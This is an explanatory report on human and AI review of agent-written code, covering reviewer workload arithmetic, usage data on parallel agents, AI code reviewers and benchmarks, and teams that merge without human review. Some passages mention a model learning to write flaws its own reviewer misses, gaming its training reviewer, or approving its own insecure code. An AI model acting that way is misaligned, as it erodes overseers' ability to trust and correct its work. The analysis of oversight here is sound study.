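The wait is 9 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 36 minutes at 80%, 81 minutes at 90% and almost three hours at 95%. It grows so sharply because a reviewer can catch up only in spare time, which is 12 minutes an hour at 80% and 6 at 90%. A review that overruns by 36 minutes therefore puts them behind for about three hours at 80% and about six at 90%.

This model fits work that keeps arriving regardless of the backlog, for example when agents automatically pick up every new bug report. One person with a fixed set of agents has a milder problem, because an agent that is waiting for review doesn't produce anything new. The table shows the effect of the same kind of random variation in that case, with runs averaging 45 minutes and reviews averaging 9 minutes.

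| Agents | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait for review | Accepted results per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 6 minutes | 16.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 9 minutes | 19.1 |
| 6 | 81% | 13 minutes | 21.6 |
| 7 | 88% | 18 minutes | 23.5 |
| 8 | 93% | 23 minutes | 24.8 |
| 10 | 98% | 38 minutes | 26.2 |

Six agents now yield about 22 accepted results instead of 27, because the reviewer sometimes has nothing to review. A seventh agent now adds nearly two results, and each further agent adds less. Real work probably varies less than in this model, so six agents would yield between 22 and 27. A supervisor who wanted to stay below the 70% limit from the operator studies would stop at four agents.

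In *Agentic Code Quality*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) writes that when changes arrive faster than a team can check them, the team can add checking capacity, slow the agents down or lower its standards. A reviewer who starts skimming to clear a backlog is lowering the team's standards, perhaps without meaning to.

### What would raise the number of accepted results

As long as there are enough agents to keep the person busy,

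accepted results per day = (minutes available for review / minutes per review) × share accepted.

The time that agents work alone doesn't appear in this formula. It determines how many agents the person needs, but not how many results the person can accept. The table applies the formula to several changes, again assuming that times are constant.

| Change | Agents needed | Accepted results per day |
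|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 27 |
| Runs take 90 minutes, reviews still take 9 | 11 | 27, each up to twice as large |
| Runs take 90 minutes, reviews take 18 | 6 | 13, each up to twice as large |
| Three quarters of reviews end in acceptance | 6 | 40 |
| Reviews take 6 minutes | 9 | 40 |
| The person reviews half the results and accepts the rest unread | 11 | 80, about 27 of which would have failed review |

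Doubling the length of runs almost doubles fan-out but doesn't increase the number of results the person accepts. Longer runs help only if each result contains more work and review time grows more slowly than the work. If twice the work takes twice as long to review, the person accepts half as many results, each twice the size, and gains nothing. If review time grows from 9 minutes to 13, they accept about 18 double-sized results, equivalent to about 37 of the original size.

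How quickly review effort grows with the work depends on what the reviewer has to read. It grows more slowly than the work for computer-checked proofs. A developer who reads every changed line has to read more in proportion to the size of the change, and may also have to consider how the parts of a larger change affect each other. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that the median size of its users' pull requests has more than doubled since the start of January, so each review may already cover more work.

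Longer runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose the result of a 45-minute run is acceptable half the time, and the result of a 90-minute run is acceptable only if both halves are. If the two halves succeed or fail independently, the acceptance rate falls to a quarter. Even with 9-minute reviews, the person accepts 13 double-sized results, which cancels the whole gain from longer runs. A reviewer could often keep the good half, but would first have to separate it from the bad half.

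Better first attempts let one person get more done without extra reviewing or more agents. At the 40% acceptance rate of the maintainers in METR's study, the day would yield 21 results, compared with 40 at a rate of 75%. Better instructions can raise the rate, as can tests that let an agent find its own mistakes, though the tests also take time to write. But the acceptance rate is a poor target by itself, because a careless reviewer can raise it by overlooking faults.

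Cutting three minutes from each review, to six minutes, produces as many accepted results as the higher acceptance rate, but only with nine agents. With the original six agents, the person would often be waiting for work and would accept only about 28 results. A clear description of the change can shorten a review without making it worse, but skipping unfamiliar files to save time means missing more faults.

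Reviewing fewer results has the largest effect on the total, but in the example a third of what the person accepts would have failed review. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm those results could do and which results the person chooses to review.

### How many agents people run

The programmer Willison was initially sceptical about running several agents, because keeping up with reviewing one was hard enough, but had begun to do it by October 2025 (*Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*). Usage data suggest that most people still run only a few.

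*Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from the software analytics company Jellyfish, covers 30 days of Claude Code use. At their busiest, 84% of users had one or two sessions active at once, and only 4.7% had four or more. Even the users with the highest peaks spent more than 80% of their active time with a single agent. The data exclude subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its own task. Excluding them makes sense for measuring fan-out, since a person usually deals only with the main agent.

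METR (2026) found similarly low numbers in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. Six of them averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents while using Claude Code, and the seventh averaged 2.32. The seventh also saved the most time by METR's estimate, but METR can't establish that running more agents was the reason. Some of the extra tasks may also have been ones nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

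People who choose to work this way run somewhat more. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly use several agents at once. Most ran two to four sessions, and eight typically ran three.

Use is heaviest at the AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes OpenAI's data on Codex, reports that 28.6% of OpenAI's workers regularly oversee five or more agents at once. But the median worker's agents ran for only 2.5 hours a day in total in June 2026, so most workers were far below the 40 hours a day that the six agents in the example would work between them. At the 99th percentile, agents ran for 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock.

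By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour its staff worked, according to *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post on an AI software firm's blog summarizing Anthropic's own study. This ratio does not imply a fan-out of six, because agents can also work at night and people do things other than supervise them. Interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person.

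That much waiting would have been disastrous in the drone study, because an unattended drone can fly into enemy defences. An idle agent uses almost no computing power, so a developer can reasonably start more agents than they can keep busy and deal with the most important results first. But while finished work waits, other changes to the code can make it out of date, and the developer gradually forgets what the task was about.

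### The cost of switching between agents

Olsen and Wood count switching between robots as part of interaction time, because an operator who turns to another robot must first work out what it was doing. Crandall and colleagues note that the robot's performance may keep falling in the meantime. Neither they nor Cummings and Mitchell could measure this switching precisely, since it happens mostly in the operator's head.

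A short delay has a large effect when it recurs in every cycle. If a developer needs three minutes to recall the task before each 9-minute review, each cycle takes 12 minutes of their time. Fan-out falls from 6 to 4.75, and they get 20 accepted results a day instead of 27. One of the Microsoft interviewees would concentrate on one session and then could not remember, or even find, what they had asked for in another.

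Agents that stop to ask questions take up more of the supervisor's time. *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions* (Martinelli, 2026) quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill's estimate that running five agents means juggling about 50 things, and recommends making most decisions before the agents start. In the example, one two-minute question per run would reduce the day's accepted results from 27 to 22, even if the developer answered at once and lost no time switching between tasks.

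Agents, like people, have trouble switching between tasks in the same session. *Switch-SWE* (2026) found that all seven coding agents it tested completed fewer tasks, at a higher cost, when they had to switch between unfinished ones. Separate sessions avoid this problem, but according to Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, they have no information about each other and share only the engineer. The engineer must then prevent conflicts between them. One of the Microsoft interviewees found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

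In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes handing this coordination to another agent. Groth, who develops Mac apps alone, used to copy bug reports from one agent to another and try to remember which agent was changing which code. Now each project has one orchestrating agent that starts the others, divides the work and reports back, so he has fewer conversations to follow. His agents made more changes to one app in two weeks than he had made in five years, but he still describes himself as the bottleneck.

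Long and colleagues tested a different kind of help with 16 developers. Each developer had 20 minutes per project for two small projects with six tasks, using standard tools for one and ParallelPilot, a program the researchers built, for the other. ParallelPilot plans which tasks can run at the same time and shows which agents have finished or need an answer. With it, developers ran 3.3 agents at their peak instead of 2.3 and completed 63% more tasks per minute. They found switching less disruptive, and their rating of how well they noticed agents that needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7. In the drone study, most of the waiting came from the same kind of lapse, where people failed to notice that a machine needed them.

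However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. They also didn't have to review or merge any code, so the experiment covers starting and tracking agents, where better tools clearly help, but not the 9 minutes per cycle that limit the reviewer in the example.

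## Using AI to review AI-written code

How much agent-written work a person can accept depends largely on how long each review takes. OpenAI, where a model reviews every pull request, reports that its weekly number of pull requests more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026. An AI reviewer, a model that checks another model's work, can find faults before a person starts reading, or review changes that no person has time to read. How much it helps depends on its catch rate and its precision, the share of its comments that are right.

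### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI built an early AI reviewer, CriticGPT, in 2024 to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. Those ratings were used to train ChatGPT, so a bug that raters overlooked could teach the model to write similar bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticize short pieces of code.

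Ordinary ChatGPT answers made poor training material for CriticGPT, because many contained no serious bug and raters struggled to judge obscure objections. So contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

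CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code, but they wrote fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but also raised more false or trivial objections. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom added any, so their critiques had fewer such objections than CriticGPT's own but were no more complete. Other raters preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

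CriticGPT also helped people find problems in answers that a rater had called flawless. When people rechecked the answers it had criticized, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Part of that gap arises because CriticGPT chose which answers people rechecked, but choosing well also helps reviewers who have little time.

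CriticGPT reviewed one short answer at a time and could not open other files. The invoice mistake in the delivery example came from an inconsistency between two programs, so CriticGPT could not have found it.

### Reading and running the rest of the code

OpenAI's later reviewer, part of Codex, can examine a whole project. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the actual change, traces how the change connects to other code, and runs code and tests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why they built it this way.

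A model reviews fastest when it sees only the changed lines, but in the delivery example it would see "more than 50" correctly become "50 or more" and have no reason to object. A reviewer with access to the whole project can search for other uses of the threshold and find the invoice program's copy. If it can also run the code, it can put a 50-euro order through both programs and show that the totals differ.

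Access to the surrounding code also prevents false alarms. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the new fee calculation fails for an empty basket. If it can open the rest of the checkout code, it may find that customers can't check out with an empty basket, and drop the objection.

Experienced engineers judged the AI reviewers' comments on recent changes to open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. The engineers' judgements are uncertain, though, as Trębacz says in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that even very experienced engineers find it hard to assess comments on code they don't maintain.

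Some of what a reviewer needs to know isn't in the code, so teams can write rules for the reviewer in AGENTS.md, the file that holds a project's instructions for agents. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that in a test by OpenAI, the reviewer found 58% of project-specific problems without such rules and 98% with them. A rule that delivery thresholds belong in one place would make the invoice mistake much easier to catch, but someone has to know about the danger before writing it.

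### Why the training reviewer should be different

OpenAI also uses automatic reviewers to train models to write code. A reviewer that misses a bug during training rewards the model for writing it, whereas a false alarm takes up nobody's time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want the reviewer to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. The reviewer can also have extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code should do.

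An AI reviewer that comments on real pull requests often has to infer the developer's intent from an incomplete description. Each false alarm takes up a person's time and makes them less likely to read the next comment. The reviewer should therefore stay silent about many suspicions that a reviewer used in training should act on.

Using the same AI reviewer to help developers and to train models could fail at both. A reviewer that flags every suspicion would give developers too many comments, while a cautious one would leave some faults unmentioned, and a model trained with it would learn that those faults go unpenalized. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to satisfy its training reviewer in ways that annoy people, such as by writing overly cautious code.

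### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which findings the reviewer should report. If *p* is the probability that a comment is right, its expected value is

*p* × saving − cost of checking − (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

The saving is the harm or work avoided if the comment is right. The developer has to check the comment whether or not it is right. A false alarm can do further damage, for example if the developer changes code that was correct. The table applies the rule to two comments, using made-up figures in minutes of work.

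| | Customers may be charged twice | A variable name breaks a convention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the comment is right | 70% | 95% |
| Saving if it is right | 300 | 1 |
| Cost of checking | 10 | 2 |
| Further cost of a false alarm | 15 | 5 |
| Expected value | 210 − 10 − 4.5 = 195.5 | 0.95 − 2 − 0.25 = −1.3 |

The comment about the variable name is more likely to be right, but it isn't worth making because, even if it were certain, checking it would take more time than it would save. The warning about double charges is worth making whenever *p* is above (10 + 15) / (300 + 15), or about 8%.

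A reviewer that followed this 8% threshold might fail in practice, because the harm from a false alarm isn't fixed. A developer who has checked eleven wrong warnings may ignore a twelfth that is correct. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass slow or noisy tools, so they chose to accept a somewhat lower catch rate for higher precision. Teams can adjust this balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between.

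How long a comment takes to check is also hard to predict. Trębacz recalls several comments that seemed wrong at first but proved right after an hour of investigation. If checking took 60 minutes, the warning about double charges would still be worth 145.5 minutes, but a developer who gave up after ten minutes would dismiss a real bug as a false alarm.

### What acceptance rates leave out

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud agent had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

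These figures don't show how many faults the reviewer missed. Suppose it reads 1,000 agent-written changes and makes one comment on each of 360, and authors correct a real fault in response to 166 of those comments, an acceptance rate of 46%. With that same acceptance rate, the reviewer would have caught 83% of the faults if the changes contained 200, but only 28% if they contained 600.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of precision. Developers may dismiss a correct comment or let an agent apply a wrong one without checking it. The lower acceptance rate for agent-written code could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on that code, or that people take less interest in code they didn't write.

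To measure a catch rate, researchers need faults they already know about. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, uses Codex to review code. According to *AI Code Review at Scale*, Datadog tested the reviewer on its own past incidents, and its engineers thought the comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined. Earlier checks had prevented none of these incidents, so even 22% would be a useful addition. However, the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments, which probably made vague warnings look more useful.

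### Is checking cheaper than producing?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that an AI reviewer can use much less computing power than the agent that wrote the code. One well-chosen check may be enough to show that a change is wrong, whereas writing a correct change may require a broad search.

They tested this by giving the reviewer different thinking budgets and measuring how many known problems it found in OpenAI's code. Even with a small fraction of the thinking used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. With small budgets, however, its catch rate fell faster on agent-written code than on human-written code, perhaps because agents had already fixed the mistakes that a quick check would find.

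An earlier AI reviewer had found the known problems, and people had confirmed them. The test could not include problems that no AI reviewer had found, so the catch rates are probably higher than they would be for problems in general.

The argument also applies better to rejecting code than to approving it. One order of exactly 50 euros is enough to show that the original checkout code is wrong. Before approving the fix, a reviewer has to check the invoices, the confirmation emails and anything else that uses the delivery fee. If the reviewer finds no problems, that doesn't show which of these it checked, if any.

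In another experiment, reviewing code cost about as much as writing it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming contest problems. GPT-5.5's drafts cost 19 cents each, and a review by Claude added about 25 cents. Claude solved problems from scratch for 23 cents each, and its solutions were correct slightly more often than GPT-5.5's were after Claude's review (91.4% against 89.7%). The set-up put reviewing at a disadvantage, though, because the reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program instead of a comment.

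### How many known faults AI reviewers find

Three studies from 2026 measured AI reviewers against known faults:

- Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, collected 234 problems that people had raised when reviewing open-source code, and turned each into an automatic test. They gave each AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent and counted a problem as found if the agent's revised code passed.
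- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, used 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into an open-source project. Other models judged whether a reviewer's comments identified the bug.
- Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All passed the usual tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole project and run code.

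| Study | Reviewers | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex, Devin, PR-Agent | 20% to 32% each, 41.5% together |
| Pereira and colleagues | Four models with two methods each; Gemini Code Assist | About 33% for the best; 8% for Gemini Code Assist |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 at three effort settings | 22% to 55% |

The first row partly reflects a strict standard. In one case, a person had asked for a text field without a length limit. Claude Code also flagged the 200-character limit as too short, but it suggested a higher limit, which failed the test. Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the AI reviewers' comments and judged 84% of them useful. The tools therefore found many real problems, but mostly not the ones that people had raised.

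Codex made 1.8 comments per pull request, compared with Claude Code's 7.3, and had the lowest overall catch rate. But on the 42 problems whose tests ran the code, each found 38%. The other tests checked the text of the code, for example for a particular design choice. Commenting less may therefore lower a reviewer's catch rate less for malfunctions than for design problems, although 42 problems are too few to be sure.

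*OpenCodeReview* (2026), by the makers of a competing tool, reports that Codex found only 5% of the problems on a different list (recall) and that 28% of its comments matched a problem on that list (precision). Correct comments about other problems therefore lower its precision.

Pereira and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 174 bugs, all of which the projects had merged, as in Datadog's test. Any people who reviewed those changes had therefore missed the bugs or let them through, so an AI reviewer that finds a third of them is useful. The best reviewers in this test used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are no longer current. The quality of a reviewer's comments can be a misleading measure of safety. The judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs.

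In Shen and colleagues' study, which used newer models, Opus at high effort rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes and only 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one in six incoming changes were wrong, as in the Django data they used, about 9% of the changes Opus accepted would be wrong, roughly half the rate before review.

Opus missed fewer wrong changes with more effort, but high effort added little over medium. It accepted 67% of wrong changes at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high, with the same two false alarms each time. At low effort, it accepted 18 changes without any recorded thinking, and six of them were wrong. In OpenAI's budget study, extra thinking mostly reduced false alarms instead, perhaps because the test contained only problems that an earlier reviewer could find.

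Shen and colleagues may understate the catch rate. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. The researchers work on a tool that has an AI reviewer check every change, so they have little reason to want poor results.

### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

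OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer use the same underlying model. If the model has learned something false about a software library, it may write faulty code and then approve it for the same reason. It could also learn to write code with flaws that its own reviews don't catch.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge both risks and say they have no clean way to measure them. They compare how often the reviewer finds problems that developers act on in agent-written code and in human-written code, and conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. This is weak reassurance, because a fault that both the agent and the reviewer overlook produces no comment. Fewer comments on agent-written code could mean that the code is better or that the reviewer shares the agent's errors.

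*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge their own code less reliably in the conversation where they wrote it. When models rated their code changes in a new conversation, they scored a working change above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated the change in the same response that produced it. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they reviewed it in the conversation where they had written it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause this bias.

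Starting a new conversation is therefore an easy improvement, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, whereas a different model might. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. But that combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment also can't show whether Claude is especially likely to overlook its own mistakes, because the errors were planted.

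Xiang and colleagues did use the models' own mistakes. The table shows the share of correct solutions.

| Author | Without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a reviewer can be useful even when it is the same model as the author. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed solutions by Claude, the stronger model, it made them worse overall, repairing 3 and breaking 13 that had worked. In ordinary code review, a developer could have rejected the changes that broke working code, but only after recognizing that they were wrong.

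### Treating a clean review as proof

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may treat a review without objections as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already started to rely on the reviewer's approval this way, though the problem is not yet prominent.

Relying too heavily on an AI reviewer can cancel its benefit. Suppose 17 of every 100 changes are wrong and a careful developer catches 60% of them, so about 7 get through. Adding a reviewer as good as Opus in Shen and colleagues' study would reduce this to about 3, if its mistakes were unrelated to the developer's. But if a clean review leads the developer to skim and catch only 10% of the errors the reviewer missed, the team would save a lot of reading time but about 7 would get through again.

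OpenAI recommends using the tool alongside human reviewers, not in place of them, and Pereira and colleagues likewise advise against letting AI reviewers decide what to merge. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes now need follow-up fixes, which suggests that the tool catches faults that would otherwise have been merged. But they give no figures, better coding models could have had the same effect, and faults that nobody has noticed don't lead to follow-up fixes. OpenAI could measure over-reliance more directly by planting faults in changes that have received a clean review and seeing how many its developers catch, much as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

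## A software product built without required human review

OpenAI recommends using its AI reviewer alongside people, but one of its teams merges code that no person has read. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how this team built a desktop application without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and some outside testers have used the product.

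### A million lines in five months

The team started with an empty project in late August 2025. Five months later the project had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

The engineers kept to their rule even when Codex got stuck. They had to work out which tool or piece of information it lacked and have Codex add it. Lopopolo recalls in the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that for the first month and a half this was ten times slower than coding by hand.

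A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is an average of about 670 lines each. An engineer who merged 3.5 pull requests a day added more than 2,300 lines, all of which a colleague would have had to read. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a summary of a later interview, dates the problem to the arrival of the third engineer, when output began to grow faster than the team could review it. In January 2026, with a newer model, output rose to between 5 and 10 pull requests per engineer per day.

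Tessl reports a further rise to 70 per engineer per week, which is probably a fourfold increase. It gives the earlier figure as 3.5 per week, but Lopopolo's original figure was 3.5 per day, or about 17.5 per working week.

### One change from prompt to merge

Suppose a tester reports that the application loses a draft when its window closes. An engineer gives Codex the report in a single prompt, and Codex does the rest:

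1. It starts its own copy of the application, reproduces the fault and records a video of it.
2. It changes the code, operates the application again to check the fix, and records a second video.
3. It reviews its own change, opens a pull request and asks other agents for reviews.
4. It answers their comments and revises the code until they are satisfied, repairs any failed builds, and merges the change.

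Codex can also read the logs and measurements from its copy of the application, so an engineer can ask for a specific result, such as a start-up time below 800 milliseconds. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep. People may comment on a pull request, but Codex asks them only when it needs human judgement.

At first, the agents' reviews sometimes never ended. Codex accepted every comment, even one that would have doubled the size of the change, and the reviewers kept commenting. The team then told the reviewers to lean towards merging and leave out minor problems, and allowed Codex to postpone or reject comments. This solved the problem, but it also made a reviewer's approval weaker evidence of good code than it sounds.

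People still decided what to build and turned users' feedback into criteria for accepting the work. Lopopolo stepped in most often when Codex had to build a new kind of feature or restructure complicated code. After merging, engineers read some of the code to see where the agents were struggling. A person had to start each release and approve a smoke test, a quick check of the main functions, before users got the new version. The "0% human review" in the interview's subtitle applies only to code before merging.

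The team later built a system called Symphony to manage its agents. If Symphony passes a pull request to a person, that person only decides whether to merge it. If they reject it, Symphony deletes the change and an agent starts over, ideally after an engineer has worked out what went wrong. Starting over means that nobody has to check which parts of an earlier review still hold after a correction, but the new attempt may contain new mistakes.

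### Turning corrections into permanent rules

Agents copy the patterns they find in a project, including bad ones. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". This took too much time as output grew, so they began turning their corrections into rules.

Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a missing timeout, which is a limit on how long a program waits for a reply. He asked Codex to add the timeout and to update the project's reliability guide to require one for every network call. Agents that write code then work from the guide, and agents that review code can use it too. When written guidance isn't enough, the team has Codex turn it into an automatic check, with an error message that explains how to fix the problem.

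The automatic checks cover things such as naming, file size and which parts of the program may depend on which others. Within those limits, agents can write the code as they like. The team first put all its guidance into one long instruction file, but this left less room for the task, went out of date and didn't make clear what mattered most. The file now has about 100 lines and mainly tells agents where to find more detailed documents.

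The engineers wrote down "golden principles" for the clean-up, such as using shared functions instead of writing new versions of them, and checking the format of incoming data instead of guessing it. Agents regularly search the code for violations and propose small corrections. According to Tessl, they take people's earlier approvals and refusals into account. Lopopolo writes that a person can review most of these corrections in under a minute.

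A quick review may be enough for a small, repetitive change, but it leaves little time to notice an exception. If an agent replaces three similar price calculations with one shared function, a reviewer could miss that one of them rounded differently for a good reason.

Permanent rules can also be wrong. One of the interviewers worried that a rule that is right for one case will later apply to cases nobody had considered. A 30-second timeout, for example, could stop a large upload that needs two minutes. Lopopolo replied that the team's agents may object to instructions. This helps if the agent recognizes the exception, but if it doesn't, it repeats one engineer's mistake throughout the program.

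### Merging first and correcting later

Lopopolo justifies merging without human review by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Reviewing a change before merging is worth it if

*p* × extra cost of correcting the fault later > cost of reviewing and waiting,

where *p* is the probability that the review catches a fault that would otherwise be merged.

Suppose review and waiting take 30 minutes, and *p* is 10%. If a fault takes an extra hour to correct after merging, review saves an average of only 6 minutes, so the team should merge without review. If the fault would send customers wrong bills that take 50 hours to sort out, review saves an average of 300 minutes and is worth the time.

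The trade-off also depends on how much a team produces. When many changes are waiting and agents can correct a mistake within the hour, delaying a merge holds up a lot of work. Lopopolo concedes that merging this freely would be irresponsible in a team with low output, where reviewers have more time and less work is waiting.

This team could also correct faults between merging and release. On a website that releases every merged change immediately, customers might encounter a fault before the team does. Even fixing it quickly doesn't undo the harm if it has already leaked private data or deleted the only copy of a file.

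Correcting a fault late takes more work if agents have copied it. At ten pull requests per engineer per day, a team of seven merges 350 changes in a working week, and any of them could repeat a bad pattern. The daily clean-up helps with patterns that the agents check for. Osmani writes that skipping review only defers the work, but a fault that nobody notices may never be fixed.

### What OpenAI did not measure

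Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults the team merged, how many changes it had to undo or how long corrections took, so readers can't tell whether merging first and correcting later saved time. The tenfold saving is the team's own estimate, and no second team built the same product with ordinary review.

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a memo on the software author Martin Fowler's website, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, also finds that the measures OpenAI describes mostly aim to keep the code well organized, and says that OpenAI's account leaves out how the team verified that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents operating the application and filming their fixes, but gives no figures on how often those fixes worked.

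According to Böckeler's later article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), the automatic checks in such a system reliably find duplicate code and missing tests, and AI reviewers find some overcomplicated solutions. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers' most common reason for stepping in was also that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong turn. Böckeler also asks how a team should interpret checks that never flag a problem, since the code may be good or the checks may be poor.

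The team had the advantage of starting without existing code, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that its methods work elsewhere without a similar investment. Böckeler compares adding such checks to an old program with running a code analysis tool on it for the first time and getting an overwhelming number of warnings. Older programs with many accumulated problems need the checks most but are the hardest to add them to. Even for its own product, the team doesn't know whether the code will stay coherent over several years.

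### Where the Claude Code team keeps people

Anthropic's Claude Code team is a useful comparison because its product is also written by AI. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that it is "100% written by Claude Code". Claude Code has far more outside users than OpenAI's internal product, so its mistakes can do more harm.

The team faced the same shortage of reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year and review became a bottleneck. Anthropic now has AI reviewers read nearly every pull request.

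Fung (2026), who directs the team's engineering, describes in *Running an AI-native engineering org* how Claude and people divide the work. Claude checks style, finds and fixes bugs, and adds tests. People review what needs their expertise: lawyers judge legal risk, security experts review sensitive code, and product managers and designers judge whether a feature suits its users. Fung expects this division to change as models improve.

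In a later account of the team's work, quoted by Willison (2026), Osmani, Lunt and Wang consider "did a human read the code?" a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Claude reviews and corrects most changes at least once before the team asks a person to look at them.

In the online shop, Claude could review the corrected comparison in the checkout code. A product manager would decide whether an order still gets free delivery when a discount brings it below 50 euros, and a security expert would review any change to how the shop stores card numbers. But someone first has to notice that a change needs to go to one of them. If an agent fixing a bug also starts writing card numbers to a log file, it may describe the change only as a bug fix, and the security expert might never see it. Fung gives no figures on how often such changes reach the right person.

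### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the general case for what these teams are doing. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, draws on existing studies and presents no new experiment. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people.
2. Human review of agent-written code gives no real assurance and can't keep up with agents' output.
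3. For routine changes, mandatory human review now costs more than it is worth.

Monperrus concludes that agents should approve most changes. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must be accountable for. Despite the paper's title, this is close to what the Claude Code team already does.

### Can agents serve every purpose of review?

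Monperrus lists four purposes of review: finding faults, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Enforcing style is the easiest to hand over, because automatic tools did much of this work before agents existed.

The evidence on finding faults is weaker. Monperrus points to SWE-bench, where the share of problems that the best systems solve rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But solving a problem is different from finding faults in someone else's solution, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected many solutions that had passed the tests. When AI reviewers were given code with known faults, they found at most 55% of them.

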